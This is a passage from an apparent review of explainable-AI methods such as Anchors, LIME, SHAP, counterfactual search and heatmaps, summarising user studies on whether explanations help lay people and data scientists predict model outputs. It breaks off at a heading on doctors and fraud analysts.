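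An anchor's precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same output as the original. Its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It estimates each candidate's precision by sampling inputs that satisfy it, keeps the ten best, and extends them. It returns the rule with the largest coverage among those that have, with high confidence, a precision of at least 95%. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default version for text instead looks for the shortest rule, because coverage can take a lot of computation and shorter rules tend to cover more inputs.

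If any output above 1/2 counts as a "yes", the rule "the first feature is 1" has a precision of only 50% at (1, 1) in both models A and B. The search therefore has to add the other feature, which gives a rule with 100% precision and 25% coverage. Both models again get the same anchor, but it covers only the input (1, 1), so a user who applies it correctly makes no prediction about (0, 0) rather than a wrong one.

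Ribeiro and colleagues measured this trade-off with simulated users, programs that applied each explanation to new cases from three datasets on income, re-arrest and loans. (Their experiment with people belongs with the other human results in the next section.)

| | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 93% to 99.7% | 1% to 29% |
| LIME, applied to every case | 66% to 81% | 100% |
| LIME, applied only above a threshold | same as Anchors | 1.5% to 22% |

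The threshold in the last row was a minimum probability from LIME's weighted sum. The best value ranged from 67% to 91% depending on the dataset and model, and the researchers found it using the test answers, which a real user would not have. LIME can therefore support accurate predictions on some new cases, but a user can't tell from the explanation which cases those are.

High-precision anchors tend to have low coverage, especially when the model is complicated. The lowest coverage in the table, 1%, was for a neural network that predicted re-arrest. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) found relatively high coverage for decision trees and random forests, but not for LightGBM, a more complex tree-based model. Anchors also become long near a decision boundary. When a model gave a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor needed nine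 conditions, including his age group, education, occupation and country. Several anchors together can cover more cases. In the re-arrest data, ten well-chosen anchors for one model covered about half of the cases, while a single anchor covered 5% on average.

Precision is also an average over the inputs the method samples, so it can hide errors on rare cases and may not hold if next year's applicants differ from those sampled.

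### Counterfactual search

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* sets up the search for a nearby counterfactual as finding the *x′* that minimises

λ · (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *y′* is the output the user wants and *d* is the distance from the original input *x*. The search repeats with increasing values of λ until the output is close enough to *y′*. The recommended distance divides the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then adds up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

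The choice of distance matters as much as the kernel width does in LIME. In the same article, a neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and admission test score. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3, and the network predicted a below-average result. With ordinary distance, the search found that the student would reach the average with a test score of 20.6 and an impossible grade average of 8.4. With the recommended distance, it found that the student would reach the average with a test score of 34.9 and the same grades. Both answers describe the network correctly, but they would lead the student to expect different effects from a better test score.

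A model may still use a feature that a counterfactual leaves unchanged. In this example, the counterfactuals for the Black students changed race as well as test scores, which showed that the network used race. The counterfactuals for the white students left race unchanged, although the same network produced their predictions. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) points out that counterfactuals, unlike SHAP, also do not rank the features.

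Outputs above 1/2 again count as "yes". For both models A and B, the closest counterfactual to (1, 1) changes either feature to 0, which makes the output "no". A user might reasonably expect that changing both features would also give a "no", which is right for B and wrong for A.

On its own, a counterfactual gives the output for only one other input. If the lender says the model would approve a loan of $40,000, the applicant knows the answer for $40,000 with everything else unchanged, but not for $35,000. If the counterfactual is the closest one possible, the applicant also knows that the model refuses every application closer to the original. Günther and colleagues point out that practical search programs don't guarantee the closest counterfactual, because they stop at a nearby one without proving that no nearer one exists.

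### What users need to know about the model

Günther and colleagues offer a general account of when these methods help. They start with all the models that a user considers possible and remove those that would have given a different output for the input being explained. The explanation is informative if it then rules out some further pattern of outputs on a random sample of other inputs. An explanation can meet this requirement by ruling out very little.

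By this definition, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any size. Such a tree can isolate each sampled input in its own tiny branch, so it can produce any outputs on the sample and still have the required SHAP scores. Anchors with less than perfect precision and counterfactuals that may not be the closest are also uninformative. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of these explanations is still uninformative, provided the anchors don't overlap.

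The definition is strict because it counts only what the user can rule out with certainty. An anchor with 95% precision is uninformative by this definition, even though a user who applies it to new cases like the sampled ones will be right about 95% of the time. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold with high probability to future work. Their result matters more when someone needs a guarantee about a particular case than when being right on average is enough.

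The methods become informative about unseen inputs when users know that the model is simple. For example, a decision tree with at most three yes/no questions on any path has at most eight endpoints. If an applicant and their counterfactual get different outputs, they reach different endpoints, so the outputs of at most six endpoints remain unknown.

A limit on how fast the output can change also helps. Suppose a lender reports that the estimated risk on a $40,000 loan is 30%, that the cut-off for approval is 36%, and that an extra $1,000 never changes the risk by more than one percentage point. The applicant can then work out that any loan between $34,000 and $46,000 would be approved, if nothing else changes. If the lender instead guaranteed that a smaller loan never raises the risk, approval at $40,000 would imply approval for every smaller amount. Such guarantees must be true of the model,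 and for many models only weak ones would be. For the credit model described earlier, whose estimates shifted sharply after tiny changes to the inputs, a limit on the rate of change would let applicants predict decisions only for loans very close to their own.

### Readable models as an alternative

If explanations are reliable only for simple models, a lender could follow Rudin's advice and publish a simple model instead. Anyone who can read models A and B can see what each will output at (0, 0).

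Rudin's main example comes from US criminal justice, where courts use a proprietary score called COMPAS to judge whether someone is likely to be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for short lists of rules, produced this alternative from data on Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
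- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, the two had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. The printed list, treated as an explanation of itself, has 100% precision and 100% coverage in the terms used for Anchors. A lawyer can work out the output for a 30-year-old client with two prior offences, and see that it would change if the client had four. Short models also need fewer data entries, so there are fewer chances for error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with 3% of forms with three.

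Rudin claims that readable models can match black boxes mainly where the data are structured and the features are meaningful, as in credit scoring, criminal justice and many medical risk scores. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the results of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable results helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did. Some of the raw data were free-text repair tickets, which suggests that people can sometimes turn messy material into readable features.

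Finding the best short rule list or scorecard is computationally hard, although CORELS solved the Florida case in under a minute. Many organisations also lack staff who can build such models, and companies that sell predictions have a financial reason to keep their models secret. Rudin therefore suggests a rule against using a black box for certain important decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate a readable model would be.

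The argument is much weaker for images, sound and free text. Ribeiro and colleagues note that almost no readable set of rules suits text or images, because they have too many possible features. Rudin replies that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but accepts that interpretability is much harder to define there. A model that shows which parts of an X-ray it compared with earlier cases may be easier to check, but a doctor still couldn't calculate its output for the next X-ray by hand. The same is true of language models that answer open-ended questions, because no short list of rules could replace them.

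## Experiments in which people predict simple models

The impossibility theorems cover only the worst case. To test how well people predict ordinary models with the help of explanations, researchers have asked students and online workers to predict the outputs of models that classify film reviews, photographs or wines, or that estimate apartment prices.

### Prediction before and after explanations

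Hase and Bansal ran the first tests that isolated the effect of explanations on how well people predict a model's outputs. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them took a second test, and together the participants made 2,166 predictions. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Both networks were right a little over 80% of the time.

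Each test used one kind of explanation. Besides LIME and Anchors, the study included a prototype model, which classifies an input by its similarity to a stored example and shows that example, and a decision-boundary method, which edits the input step by step until the output flips. A composite explanation combined all four. The students made each prediction without explanations and later repeated it with them. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. Its columns divide the same responses by data and, separately, by type of test.

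| | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchors | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only two gains were statistically significant, one from LIME on income data and the other from prototypes in counterfactual tests. Both estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for LIME runs from about 2 to 20 points. Even if no method had any effect, about one of the 20 estimates would pass the usual significance threshold by chance.

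One item shows how an explanation can fail. The model had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the Anchors explanation gave a rule whose only condition was the word "bittersweet". Replacing that word with "teary" and changing two others turned the output negative. The rule no longer applied to the edited sentence, so it did not help the students. Across all methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were right after explanations.

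Colin and colleagues object that everyone saw the material first without explanations and then with them, so practice may account for some of the improvement. No group repeated the test without explanations to rule this out. Practice alone would not easily explain why LIME did so much better than the composite on the same income data, but chance might explain it.

The scores are now mostly of historical interest, because they come from two small networks and a few dozen students. Researchers still use the before-and-after design. In 2026, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* applied it to language models' explanations of their own answers.

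### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

People who can predict a model might also use it better, following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments with 3,800 online workers. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

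The participants estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model that added up weighted features. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and it was either "clear", with its weights on the screen, or a black box. The researchers built all versions to give the same price for the apartments they compared, so any difference between the groups came from the presentation.

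In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed the model's price, saw the actual model price and then gave their own estimate. A comparison group worked without a model. These are the average results for the ten apartments with ordinary layouts:

| Model shown | Error in guessing the model's price | Gap between own estimate and model's price | Error in own estimate |
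|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Clear, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black box, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The clear two-feature model was by far the easiest to predict. People were still off by about 11% of the average selling price of $1.2 million, although they could have found the exact answer with a short calculation using the weights on the screen. The clear eight-feature model was the hardest to predict, even harder than the black-box models.

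Being able to predict the model didn't lead people to follow it more closely. Their estimates differed from the model's prices by about the same amount whether they used the clear two-feature model or the eight-feature black box. People would have been more accurate on ordinary apartments if they had followed the model more closely, because its prices were better than the estimates they made using it.

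The last two apartments had unusual layouts. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People with a clear model stayed closer to this excessive price than people with a black box did, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected them to notice the error more often. The other unusual apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People without a model came closest to its real selling price, and people with clear models did worst. A second experiment with 750 new participants used prices typical of the whole United States and produced much the same results.

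The third experiment, with 1,000 people, used a different measure of how far people follow a model, called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a model price of $1.4 million and moves halfway, to $1.2 million, has a weight of 0.5. This measure separates people who changed their minds from people who agreed with the model all along. Participants priced all twelve apartments before they saw the model, so it could not influence their first estimates. Again, they followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the eight-feature black box. Calling the black box a "human expert" made no difference either. This time, however, people with a clear model were no worse at correcting its large mistakes.

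Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two possible reasons for the change. In the earlier experiments, people's guesses of the model's price were still on the screen when they gave their own estimates. Those with the clear two-feature model had guessed its excessive price more accurately, so the guess on their screen was higher, which may have raised their own estimates. The weights may also have distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, everyone had studied the apartments before any weights appeared.

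The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model and left out the step in which people guessed the model's price. Half the participants saw a warning that an apartment's layout was unusual. Without the warning, people with the clear model priced the three-bathroom apartment at an average of $1.43 million, compared with $1.32 million for those with the black box. With the warning, both groups averaged $1.27 million. The difference without a warning can't come from guessing the model's price, since nobody did so. Distraction is the more likely cause, although the researchers didn't record what people looked at or thought about.

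People can therefore predict a model's output without noticing that it is wrong. Someone who has learned that each bathroom adds $350,000 can predict the model's price for a three-bathroom apartment without asking whether that price makes sense. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimates first, and hiding the model's workings until users ask to see them. They also stress that clear models have other uses. For example, they knew which apartments the model would misprice because they could read its weights.

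### Where a model looks and what it sees there

For photographs, feature attributions are usually heatmaps that highlight the parts of the image that most influenced the output. Colin and colleagues tested six such methods with online workers. Each participant saw heatmaps from one method, no explanations, or a control map that highlighted eye-catching areas without using the model. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for seven new ones. Only the studied images came with explanations, and participants could look back at them during the test.

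The study scored each method by its utility:

utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

The final score averages this ratio over the three rounds. A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference.

| | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
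| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky and wolf model had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. Half of the outputs that participants saw were wrong, so recognising the animal did not help them predict the model. A heatmap that highlighted the snow revealed that the model was using the background. With Grad-CAM, people predicted between 78% and 86% of the outputs, depending on the round, compared with 56% to 66% without explanations. This gain of about 21 points was far larger than any in Hase and Bansal's study. The gains on leaves were smaller but significant for three methods.

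The fox photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use as a standard test. The model often confused the two species, and half of its outputs in the experiment were again wrong. None of the six explanation methods helped people predict the model's outputs better than training without explanations did.

Colin and colleagues found that the best predictor of the failure was how similar the highlighted areas looked in the two classes. A heatmap can show that the model relied on a fox's ears, but not whether their shape, size or colour mattered. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of only three tasks, which differed in other ways too. Unfaithful heatmaps did not explain the failure, since the methods that scored best on a standard automated test of faithfulness were, if anything, slightly less useful to people. The heatmaps' visual complexity did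 not account for the difference between tasks either.

More recent explanation methods are designed to show what the model has recognised as well as where. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) link a model's internal features to parts of an image and check each link by blurring the part to see whether the feature switches off. They ran the same utility test with 465 people. Their method did significantly better than two older ones that also look for recognisable visual patterns, both on huskies and wolves and on otters and beavers. But on the two foxes the difference wasn't significant, and the people who saw no explanations had the best score. They already predicted 84% to 89% of the outputs correctly, so even perfect explanations could have raised the utility score only to about 1.17.

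In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied faithfulness again, with tighter control. They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Each curve's class depended on a peak or dip hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heatmap marked where to look, and the researchers moved it sideways to set how much of it covered the peak or dip. After 20 practice curves with feedback, people predicted the AI's classification of 20 more with the heatmaps in view.

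| Share of the heatmap in the right place | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

People would be right 50% of the time by guessing. Heatmaps that were at most 70% accurate clearly made their predictions worse, but the difference between heatmaps that were 100% and 85% accurate was too uncertain to interpret. This experiment varied only the heatmap's position, whereas Colin and colleagues had compared methods that differed in many ways, so it is better evidence that faithfulness matters to people.

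Of the 51 people who saw perfect heatmaps, only 23 predicted at least 80% of the classes correctly, and most of the others stayed near chance. The heatmaps showed participants where to look, but they had to work out for themselves that peaks and dips mattered. Only 12 of the 23 successful participants could name that rule afterwards, though the other 11 may have learned it without being able to put it into words. Because everyone saw some heatmap, the study can't show whether the misplaced ones were just no help or worse than none.

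### Reasoning with rules and with weights

Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether rules or weights help people more. Ribeiro et al. found that their Anchors rules made people's predictions more precise with less effort, but Hase and Bansal saw the clearest gain with LIME, which uses weights. The tests also differed in that only Hase and Bansal required an answer for every input.

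Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, studied how people reason with each kind of explanation. They trained small neural networks to classify wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, using six attributes for each. Participants saw the classes only as "Type 1" and "Type 2", so they couldn't rely on what they knew about wine or mushrooms. The explanations were simple stand-ins for the whole network, either a weighted sum or a small decision tree. The stand-ins agreed with the network on 90% of the cases in the test.

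The researchers first asked 24 students to think aloud as they worked, and identified seven strategies:

| Task | Explanation | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | Weights | Multiplied values by weights, added them up roughly and checked the sign |
| Predict the output | Weights | Skipped the arithmetic and judged by eye which high or low values pushed which way |
| Predict the output | Rules | Followed the tree from one threshold to the next |
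| Change the output | Weights | Calculated how far the total was from zero, then divided by an attribute's weight |
| Change the output | Weights | Moved an influential attribute until the output seemed likely to flip |
| Change the output | Rules | Moved one value across a threshold in the tree |
| Change the output | Either | Repeated a change from an earlier case |

The main experiment involved 340 online participants and 27,600 trials. Another 300 people failed a comprehension check and did not take part, so the results describe people who could already read the explanations. Participants saw rules, weights or a random mix of the two. They could see the explanation in some trials and had to remember it in others.

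Neither rules nor weights were the better explanation overall. With the explanation on the screen, people predicted the mushroom model correctly 78.7% of the time with rules and 65.6% with weights. When they had to predict the wine model from memory, they were correct 72.3% of the time with weights and 63.9% with rules.

In the counterfactual task, participants had to change one attribute so that the network would give the other output. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed this version of the task, which demands more than predicting the effect of a change someone else has chosen. People succeeded less often than in the forward task. On wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules.

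Rawshan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to reasoning backwards. To predict an output with weights, people only need to judge whether the total is above or below zero. To change the output, they need to know how far the total is from zero, choose an attribute and work out how much to change it. With a tree, crossing a threshold can lead to a different branch with the same output. The stand-in's boundary also differs from the network's, so a change just large enough to flip the stand-in's output may not flip the network's.

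Many participants seem to have avoided this work. The researchers built a computer model of the participants' reasoning and used it to estimate that people with rules repeated an earlier change in about 43% of trials. This strategy was the fastest and the least accurate. The researchers inferred the figure from these participants' choices and did not ask them how they had reasoned.

The comparison between the two tasks isn't entirely fair. Random guessing gets half of the forward predictions right, while a random change to a wine may rarely flip the output. Everyone also did the counterfactual task second, when they may have been more tired or more familiar with the explanations.

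### Ratings of explanations

People's ratings of an explanation can differ from how much it helps them predict a system, although ratings are much easier to collect than test results. Hase and Bansal asked the students to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". On the income task, the composite explanations received the second-highest rating, 5.10, but improved accuracy by a third of a percentage point. Prototypes received the lowest rating on that task, 4.20, although they were the only method with a clear gain in counterfactual tests.

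In the counterfactual tests, higher ratings were not reliably associated with correct predictions. For incomes, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points. This range is consistent with a weak relationship, but not one strong enough for ratings to replace a prediction test.

People's confidence in a model can also be misleading. In the first apartment experiment, people given the clear two-feature model said they were slightly more confident in its price predictions than people given the eight-feature black box, but they followed it no more closely. The second experiment found no clear difference in stated confidence.

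Baer and colleagues found that when heatmaps were less correct, people's sense of understanding fell much less than their accuracy in predicting the AI. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With heatmaps only 55% in the right place, 37% still agreed, although that group predicted barely better than chance. Ratings of understanding correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were perfect (0.28 to 0.43), but in most cases hardly at all when they weren't. This limits what a company or regulator can learn from these ratings, since users usually can't check whether an explanation is correct.

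*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes controlled studies with people as difficult to scale, although Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at only about $50. Some researchers now use language models as predictors instead, but these can show the same gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), explanations made two language models more confident but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

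### Why the results differ

The number of features matters most when people have to combine all of them. When people could see the weights, going from two features to eight nearly doubled their error in guessing apartment prices. Rawshan and colleagues also varied the size of their explanations, from three weights to six and from two tree levels to three, but found no significant effect. Their participants only had to choose between two classes, and some of the students who thought aloud said they ignored small terms, which often doesn't change a classification but would change a price.

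The shape of the model also affects which explanation works. A weighted sum suits a model in which each attribute steadily raises or lowers the output, as in the wine data. The mushroom data had more abrupt and interacting patterns, which a tree can represent more easily. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller, so these patterns may not fully explain why rules did well there. According to the computer model of participants' reasoning, rough arithmetic worked better on mushrooms, while judging by eye worked better on wine, where the size of the numbers made them harder to multiply and add mentally.

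Results also depend on whether people can see the explanation during the test. When people had to remember rules instead of seeing them, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine. Having to remember weights made no significant difference. Some of Hase and Bansal's students reported trouble remembering what they had learned from the 16 examples in the forward test, which may have hidden a benefit of the explanations. Which version of the test is more realistic depends on the user. A refused loan applicant can reread the letter before applying again, but a loan officer who handles many cases a day may have to rely on memory.

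Finally, people can often predict an accurate model's outputs by working out the right answer themselves. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a test on beer reviews and news articles in which the models were right on 80% to 90% of the chosen texts. A participant who recognised the topic of every news article would score at least 80% without learning anything about the model. The same strategy would score 50% in Hase and Bansal's balanced forward test.

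*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) separately measures how well participants predict a model's output and how well they identify birds in photographs themselves. It counts a prediction as correct if the participant picks the same species as the model, even if both are wrong.

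## What lay people and experts understand from explanations

Most people in these prediction experiments were students or online workers with no special knowledge of machine learning. Data scientists might get more from an explanation because they know how models work, and doctors or fraud analysts might because they know the kinds of cases involved. However, researchers have rarely tested whether these groups can predict a system's outputs. They have more often tested whether people could read a chart, find a fault or make a better decision. Many studies also ask people how well they think they understand the system.

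### Lay people and the illusion of understanding

People tend to think they know how complicated things work until they have to explain them. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether SHAP explanations produce the same illusion about AI.

The participants played private lenders on a fictional lending website. They saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a default risk estimated by a model that combined 100 decision trees and used seven features. Red shading marked feature values that raised the estimate, blue marked those that lowered it, and stronger colours meant larger SHAP scores. Participants could also load more requests or invent one and see the model's estimate. Forty people took part with a moderator on a video call, and 107 online workers did so on their own.

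Participants repeatedly rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 4 meant they understood which features mattered more than others, and 7 meant they understood the effect of each value and possible interactions.

| Average rating after | With a moderator | Online, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the model's estimates only | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
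| Predicting the model's estimates | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing how well they had predicted | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The prediction test had eight questions. Six asked which of five bands the model's estimate for a new request would fall into, and two asked which of three requests had the highest or lowest estimate. Someone guessing would get 1.86 right on average. People with a moderator got 2.85 right and the online workers got 2.66.

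The online workers became less confident only when they saw their results, and then rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations. A company that surveys users right after showing them an explanation would therefore measure their confidence at its highest. Nobody took the prediction test without explanations, so the study shows that people were overconfident but not whether SHAP helped them.

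Accurate information can also give people the wrong idea of a model. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than if it had predicted a pass for everyone. The 83 online participants each saw the model's predictions for eight candidates. One group saw little else besides the candidates' profiles, a second also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw those figures, charts of each candidate's features, and three similar candidates. The similar candidates appeared with their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped to hide the pattern in those predictions.

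No participant fully worked out what the model used, and only three worked out part of it. People with the fullest display agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. They were also less likely than those with the least information to mention problems with race or gender. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have revealed what the model used, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have interpreted them.

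Explanations in plain words get good ratings. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a system that uses a language model to turn SHAP scores into short narratives. In its survey, 92% of respondents who weren't data scientists considered the narratives easy to interpret. This doesn't show that they could predict the explained model's next output. A readable explanation can also be wrong, like the credit rationale that reversed the effects of age and income.

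Some people may not read explanations closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), a study of AI decision support, assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail, but its data showed that this was wrong.

### How people misread charts, rules and counterfactuals

*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) lists several questions that an explanation can answer, including why the system produced an output and what it would do if something changed. SHAP and LIME answer the first question, but predicting a new output requires an answer to the second. Many misreadings come from using an explanation of why the system produced one output to predict what it would do in another case.

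In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), people wrongly thought they could learn from Shapley explanations what to change to get a different output. In the credit case, an applicant might wrongly conclude from the score of +0.33 for loan size that a somewhat smaller loan would reduce the risk by a similar amount.

Six of Chromik and colleagues' participants thought aloud while they explored the loan model. They all realised that features interacted, but often over- or underestimated how much. Some expected each feature to push the estimate steadily in one direction, so that two dependents would have the same effect as one, but larger. When they found exceptions, they called the AI illogical. Others remembered fragments, such as that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed that gender also mattered in those cases. Several found it hard to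 tell whether an unusual case was an exception or a sign of a general pattern.

The design of a chart can cause further mistakes. LIME's charts put a range beside each numerical feature, such as "income below $40,000". According to *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), most of the confusion among LIME users came from ranges that varied between examples of the same class for no stated reason. One user couldn't understand why the same range appeared for examples in different classes. These ranges are bins that LIME creates, so the output doesn't necessarily change at their edges. Two SHAP users in the same study said the changing scale of the plots had misled them.

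There is less direct evidence about how people misread rules. They might apply a rule to cases it doesn't cover, or assume that the output changes whenever the rule stops applying. Rules may also encourage shortcuts, since participants in Rawshan and colleagues' study often seem to have reused earlier changes.

Counterfactual explanations can make it harder for people to predict other cases. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, they significantly weakened people's ability to generalise, possibly because they drew attention to the features a person could change and away from the others. People generalised much better from transparent explanations, which describe how the algorithm works as a whole. They considered transparent explanations easier to understand than Shapley explanations, but did better on the test of understanding with Shapley explanations.

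Users seem to need some background knowledge to understand explanations. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a survey of user studies, reports that non-experts found SHAP complex, mainly because it uses probabilities, but found it informative once they understood it. The survey recommends SHAP for AI experts and people who already know the basics.

### Data scientists

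Technical training doesn't guarantee that people will read these explanations correctly. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP with a black-box model. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can see each feature's effect on a chart.

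The researchers had built common data problems into the task. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, to imitate a careless way of filling in missing values. This made the model's predictions jump at age 38, but only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One user of the readable model wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and concluded that the jump made sense. On average, participants identified 2.5 of six problems, even though any sign of doubt or confusion counted as identifying one. They rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

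Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience about charts that score how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Only 5.6% accurately described what the score axis meant in explanations of single predictions, and another 16.4% were partly right. More than half didn't understand it at all, and people often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the real outcomes. Someone who makes that mistake can't use the chart to predict the model's output, even if they can correctly identify the third most important feature.

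People who used the readable model answered more questions about the charts correctly than SHAP users did, and found the work less demanding. The two groups looked at different models, though with similar accuracy, so the model itself might explain part of the difference. The survey didn't test whether either group could predict outputs for new people.

Some participants saw charts in which the researchers had swapped the feature names so that the least influential features appeared to be the most influential. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but about as willing to deploy it. About two thirds of all survey participants considered the models ready for deployment. People with more machine-learning experience generally read the charts better and were more cautious about deployment. However, one person with four years' experience found no warning signs in a manipulated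 chart, while another with two months' questioned the jump in the age curve.

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) used a simulation test with 43 people who had machine-learning experience. They completed two tasks with models that detected trains and buses in photographs. In the first, they chose between two models, one of which had learned from images in which cars, vans and trucks were wrongly labelled as trains or buses. Most questions asked which model was more likely to be right about a particular image. In the second, they predicted whether a model's output would change after the researchers blurred part of the image.

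Some participants saw heatmaps only while they studied 32 examples, and others also saw them during the test. The study used two common methods, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, and an artificial "oracle" heatmap that the researchers designed to reveal as much as possible. When participants could see the oracle heatmap during the first task, the difference between the two models' heatmaps always indicated the right answer.

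| Heatmaps | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, study only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, study only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, study only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, study and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, study and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, study and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without heatmaps was significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. With about six people in each group, the study could easily have missed a useful gain or a harmful effect. But even people who saw the oracle throughout were far from perfect, which means many of them didn't recognise what the highlights meant.

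The participants' descriptions of the models suggest that heatmaps can distract people from simple patterns. In the blurring task, 83% of people without heatmaps mentioned that the model's "no train or bus" outputs stayed the same after blurring, compared with 33% of those who saw the oracle and 12.5% of those who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. One Grad-CAM user thought the model had trouble with vehicles at certain angles. In the model-choice task, the oracle helped people describe the faulty model. About 42% of those who saw it mentioned that the model mistook other vehicles for trains or buses, compared with 17% of people without heatmaps. However, the oracle group wasn't significantly better at choosing between the models.

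### Doctors, fraud analysts and reviewers

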